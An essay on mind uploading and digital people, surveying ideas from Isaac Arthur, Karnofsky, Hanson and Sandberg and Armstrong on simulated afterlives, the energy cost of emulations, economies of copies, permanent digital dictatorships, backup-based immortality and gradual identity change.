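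Even the third possibility doesn't imply that we have an afterlife. A historian who simulated the fourteenth century to study the plague would have no research reason to keep simulating the victims afterwards. *The Simulation Hypothesis and the Heaven Clause*, which its author presents as "a fun thought experiment", explores why builders might have to code an afterlife. Turchin's builders would include one, since the purpose of his simulation is to revive the dead. He ends his talk by saying that we may already be inside it.

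Turchin wants the AI to switch off a person's experience whenever pain becomes too strong and calculate what the person would have done, so that the simulation doesn't create needless suffering. Anyone who has felt severe pain, such as from a kidney stone, therefore has some evidence that they are not in a simulation of this kind, unless its builders set the threshold very high.

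## How uploaded people would live together, and how they could still die

In his description of "Life as a Digital Being", Arthur leaves open whether digital minds would deal with our world or keep to virtual ones, perhaps whole simulated universes. He groups uploaded humans, transhumans (people altered well beyond the ordinary human range) and artificial intelligences together as "minds entirely on computers".

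### Daily life

Contact with the physical world looks easier. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky points out that a digital person could pilot a robot or answer real emails from a virtual office. Her colleagues would know her as well as they know anyone they have never met in person. The cellist could ring her sister every Sunday, though she would have to slow down to normal speed for the call. Uploads who dealt with biological people would therefore tend to live at a different speed from those who dealt mostly with each other, and the two groups might find it hard to stay friends.

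Perry, who writes about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), imagines a cheerful, wholly virtual life in *Some Thoughts on "Coming Back"*. A woman called Kirsten wakes up free of cancer on a platform orbiting the sun, along with about a million other people. She gets her dog back, and a replica of her home town to share with a few dozen others. The crowds at the shopping mall are "avatars", which the system generates much as a sleeping brain produces the people in a dream, so they need very few resources. But another character, who lost his whole family, finds that avatars of them can hurt more than they help.

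Kirsten is uneasy about living in a fantasy, so her guide suggests a planetarium that shows the real sky. The offer is kind, but it can't settle her doubts, because an operator trying to deceive her would also build a planetarium.

Arthur puts uploads and AIs in a single group, but they would differ greatly at the start, because an upload has a childhood, relatives and the habits of an animal body, and an AI has none of these. The difference might not last. Karnofsky imagines uploaded couples having children whose minds are hybrids of their own, and he thinks it reasonably likely that digital people would soon be quite unlike today's humans. After a few generations of freely editing their minds, the cellist's descendants could have more in common with an AI than with her.

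### Small, efficient and hard to see

Arthur's episode *The Fermi Paradox: Digital Empires & Miniaturization* (2021) considers whether uploading could explain why we see no aliens in such a large and old galaxy. Many people, he writes, expect humanity to move into virtual worlds that are "vastly more efficient and compact", and aliens might have done the same.

Whether uploads would be efficient depends on how much computing each one needs, and the estimates are very far apart. Karnofsky cites a report whose best guess for reproducing a brain's inputs and outputs is 10^15 operations per second, with a high-end estimate of 10^22. The 10^19 that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a human-scale emulation lies in between. A leading AI chip draws roughly a kilowatt, so today's hardware would need the following amounts of power:

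| Operations per second | Chips | Power for one upload at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | 1 kilowatt |
| 10^19 | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
| 10^22 | 10 million | 10 gigawatts |

The average American uses around 10 kilowatts, counting transport, heating and industry. On the lowest estimate, an upload would use less than that. On the middle one, she would use as much as 1,000 Americans, and on the highest, she would need the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. Nearly all of that power becomes heat, and running her faster multiplies both the power she needs and the heat she produces.

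Better hardware could change this. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, that is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. If each of the 10^19 operations erased 100 bits, the minimum would be only 3 watts, less than a living brain uses. Arthur's premise is therefore doubtful for today's chips but well within the limits of physics.

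Fast minds would also have a reason to live close together. Even at the speed of light, sending a question to the far side of the Earth and getting an answer takes at least 0.13 seconds. That would feel like over two minutes to someone running at 1,000 times normal speed, and like a day and a half to someone running at a million times.

None of this makes a civilization invisible, though. If running a person takes a thousandth of the energy and the population grows a thousandfold, total energy use is unchanged, and so is the waste heat an astronomer might detect. Karnofsky expects this kind of growth. In his account, digital people find space easier to settle than we do, because they can live anywhere computers can run, and they eventually leave the solar system to get more energy and metal. Arthur's suggestion works only if nearly every civilization chooses not to expand this way, since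 even one that did could be conspicuous.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic examine a version that allows for some expansion. The minimum energy for computing falls with temperature, so a joule allows more computation as the universe cools, eventually up to 10^30 times as much. A civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible would spread out briefly to collect raw materials and then wait, compact and mostly inactive, for the universe to cool. Stars would waste their fuel during the wait, so a very patient civilization would want to put them out, which we might be able to detect.

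Arthur returned to the Fermi paradox in "Post-Biological Civilizations", spending almost ten minutes on it and 90 seconds on society and culture. He widens the subject from digital minds to machine bodies and stranger forms, and asks what happens to identity and purpose when nobody needs a body. Karnofsky and the economist Robin Hanson have worked out in more detail how a society of uploads might support itself.

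### An economy of copies

Popular culture mostly treats uploading as a way to avoid death. In Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)*, Karnofsky calls avoiding death "small potatoes" compared with the effects of copying people, speeding them up and controlling their surroundings.

Training a surgeon takes decades, but copying a digital one would take only hardware. In Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, Karnofsky writes that the economy has doubled every few decades over the past century, and that an ability to copy people could shorten this to a year or a month. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times larger after a year. Digital people could push growth further by running faster than we do. They could also copy themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem, then keep and copy the most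 successful version. Karnofsky says little about what happens to the other copies, though he considers them people too.

Physical work would slow this down. If a factory needs three months to make a batch of chips, an engineer running at 1,000 times normal speed experiences the wait as 250 years. Karnofsky replies that digital people could design robots to do the mining and manufacturing. That would help a great deal, but the robots would still have to move real metal.

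He also expects large gains in social science. Someone curious about meditation could have a copy try it for several years, possibly sped up, and then compare the copy with herself. This would be a cleaner comparison than any trial we can run now, but she would mainly learn about herself. Researchers would still need many different volunteers to learn what meditation does for people in general. They would also need strict rules on consent, since the copy would have to spend years meditating.

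In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson argues that the same ability to copy emulated people, or "ems", would produce a much less comfortable economy. Suppose, for illustration, that the hardware to run a digital accountant costs $20 a day, while accountants earn $200. Anyone who runs another copy of her gains $180 a day, so people keep making copies until the growing supply of accountants pushes the wage down to about $20. If the hardware then gets cheaper, the wage falls again. The accountants needn't be hungry or ill, because virtual food and health cost almost nothing, but they can't afford to stop working.

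The argument depends on copying being profitable, and the law could prevent that. In the regulated world that Karnofsky sketches in his FAQ, each new digital person needs a prepaid server contract that lasts until at least 100 years after the birth of the human they came from. The same requirements apply to copies, who owe their creators nothing. A 40-year-old accountant who wanted a copy would have to buy 60 years of server time, which costs $438,000 at $20 a day, and would have no claim on the copy's earnings. Copying would become more like having a child than hiring staff. Enforcement is the weak point, because a single country that allowed cheap copying could supply accountants to the whole world before other legislatures had finished debating the issue.

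Karnofsky says *The Age of Em* inspired much of his essay, but he finds it too specific in many places and doesn't expect a real world of digital people to look much like it. Perry objects more to the location than to the economics. He thinks an em city on Earth would have to deal with power grids, pollution and the climate, and he would rather put it in orbit with its own supply of sunlight. In his story, Kirsten never runs out of money, though her guide mentions that her hosts have "hopes and expectations" of the people they revive.

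A more basic objection applies to both Hanson and Karnofsky. Karnofsky thinks digital people could arrive within decades because advanced AI might speed up the science. myst 05, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that an AI able to build a digital human would probably be advanced enough to be conscious itself, so nothing resembling a human being would be needed. Employers wouldn't need uploaded people either. If an AI does the accounts for $5 a day, nobody will pay $20 to run an uploaded accountant, and Hanson's crowded labour market never forms. Karnofsky can partly answer this because he counts such an AI as a digital person if it has moral value and human-level skills. His predictions about growth could then still hold, but the uploaded accountant would still be out of work.

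Uploads of the dead would then have to live on savings or charity. An upload costing $20 a day needs $7,300 a year, which a $365,000 fund could supply indefinitely if it earned 2% above inflation and nobody taxed it or stole from it. According to TheTVDB's *The Economics of Immortality* (2025), Arthur has made an episode on what it costs to live forever, covering topics from nanobots to mind uploads. He doesn't take a side on wages in his descriptions of the episodes on digital life.

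Employers who kept uploads on might want to alter them. myst 05 suspects that virtual workers would ultimately have their brain circuitry tweaked without limit. An employer might first remove boredom, then anything else that used computing power without improving the accounts. If that included consciousness, competition could lead to the kind of future Arthur raises in "Post-Consciousness Civilizations", in which awareness "may no longer be required". Karnofsky thinks that digital people without consciousness could still be enormously productive, spread through space and insist that they were conscious.

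### A government that nobody can remove

Controlling the environment could make digital people very safe. In Karnofsky's account, a virtual world could make violence impossible by never transmitting the signals of a punch or a gunshot. The same control could make a government permanent, which he calls lock-in.

In Arthur's scenario, a community of digital people forms its own government, which turns authoritarian and repeals their rights. Its leader then gets into the source code of the virtual world, or sends robots to alter the server, and makes certain facts unchangeable, such as who is in power. If the citizens are about to overthrow him, the software blocks the action or resets everything to an earlier state. They can't outlive him because he doesn't age. People outside could still hack or destroy the server, but after a long period of space settlement, the server might be light years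 from anyone who cared.

The reset is hard to program because the software has to recognise a change in who holds power, and a dictator can keep his title for centuries while his ministers make all the decisions. It also has to reset the citizens' memories, or they will try again with better information. And the server needs energy and spare parts from the physical world, where the virtual world's rules don't apply, so whoever controls the repair robots has some power over the dictator. These problems make permanent rule less likely, but even a 10,000-year regime would do great harm.

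Karnofsky acknowledges that few people have analysed lock-in in depth, but he also sees a good use for it. A fair and prosperous society could use it to protect basic rights permanently, or to make sure no dictator ever gained power. He is right to warn against doing this hastily, because reformers who had locked in their best ideas in 1800 would have left most women without a vote.

The answer to Arthur's question about heavens and hells depends on this kind of control, and Karnofsky agrees with him that the result could be either. Karnofsky adds that the way people first set up a digital society could permanently determine which one it becomes. Arthur doesn't raise that possibility in his descriptions of these episodes.

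### Why backups don't make anyone immortal

In "Digital Death", Arthur considers whether immortality could last over astronomical spans of time. The basic difficulty is that any fixed yearly chance of dying, however small, makes death certain in the long run, as Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) point out in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*.

Backups reduce the chance enormously. As an illustration, suppose the cellist keeps three backups in different places, each with a 1% chance of loss every year, and that at the end of each year a technician replaces any that are gone. If the losses are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is

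0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million years on average. Now add a disaster that would destroy all three together, such as a war or a fault in software that they share, with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. The total risk is now about 0.000101 a year, and the average falls to about 9,900 years.

| Backups, each with a 1% yearly risk | Average time until all are gone |
|---|---|
| One | 100 years |
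| Three, never replaced | 183 years |
| Three, replaced yearly | 1,000,000 years |
| Three, replaced yearly, plus the shared disaster | 9,900 years |
| Four, replaced yearly, plus the shared disaster | 10,000 years |

Most of the benefit comes from the technician, because three backups that nobody replaces last less than twice as long as one. When the calculation includes the shared disaster, a fourth backup gains the cellist only about a century, and she would do better to move one of the first three to another planet. The shared risk could also be mundane, since all three backups may disappear at once if one company holds them and she stops paying.

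An uploaded person with a one-in-a-million risk of dying each year would live a million years on average, which is still short by Arthur's standard. She would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years and practically no chance of lasting a billion, while the smallest stars will shine for trillions of years.

Sandberg and Armstrong found that an upload can get round the fixed risk by continuing to add backups. Suppose the cellist starts with three, adds a fourth in year 10, a fifth in year 100, and another each time her age as an upload grows tenfold. The chance of losing everything is then about 9 in a million over the first nine years, 0.9 in a million over the next 90, and a tenth of the previous figure in each later period. The total risk for all time is 1 in 100,000, and after a billion years she needs only 12 backups.

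That result holds only if the backups fail independently, and Sandberg and Armstrong think shared risks would dominate in practice. Some come from the backup system itself, such as a fault in the program that checks for missing copies, and can be reduced by running several such systems that repair one another. Others have no remedy. For example, matter that can store information may be unstable over long enough periods, in which case every backup would be lost. Arthur discusses whether intelligence could survive after the stars have faded and even atoms are nearing their end in another episode, "Civilizations At The End Of Time".

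### Changing into someone else

An upload could also disappear without losing any data, by gradually changing into a different person. She would learn and forget as she ran, even if someone maintained an unchanged backup. Karnofsky expects copies to think just like their originals at first and then diverge as their experiences differ. An upload would diverge from her earlier self in the same way.

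Suppose the cellist loses 1% of her remaining original memories and traits every ten years of experience and replaces them with new ones. After 80 years she still has 92% of the original ones, after 1,000 years 37%, and after 10,000 years 0.004%. If she runs at 1,000 times normal speed, those 10,000 years take ten calendar years. Her backups would probably still be intact, but the person running on the computer would remember nothing about the cello.

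People who think survival needs only an unbroken chain, in which each day's mind grows out of the previous day's, can say she is still alive. For Parfit, who cared about psychological connection, almost everything that mattered about her survival has been lost, gradually and perhaps with her full approval. Most of us don't mourn the five-year-olds we used to be, and she may not mourn the cellist.

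If the cellist wanted to stop changing, she could refuse to learn, or restore an old backup every century or so, but restoring a backup would erase whoever she had since become. Karnofsky describes a smaller-scale example, an experiment in which New Yorkers make copies of themselves that move to Chicago. Afterwards, any Chicago copy who wishes she had stayed in New York can choose to replace herself with another copy of the New York version. He notes that this raises questions about personal identity, but says that for social science it matters only that some people would be happy to take part. If the experiment lasted five years, the replacement would not remember Chicago or recognise the friends her predecessor had made there.
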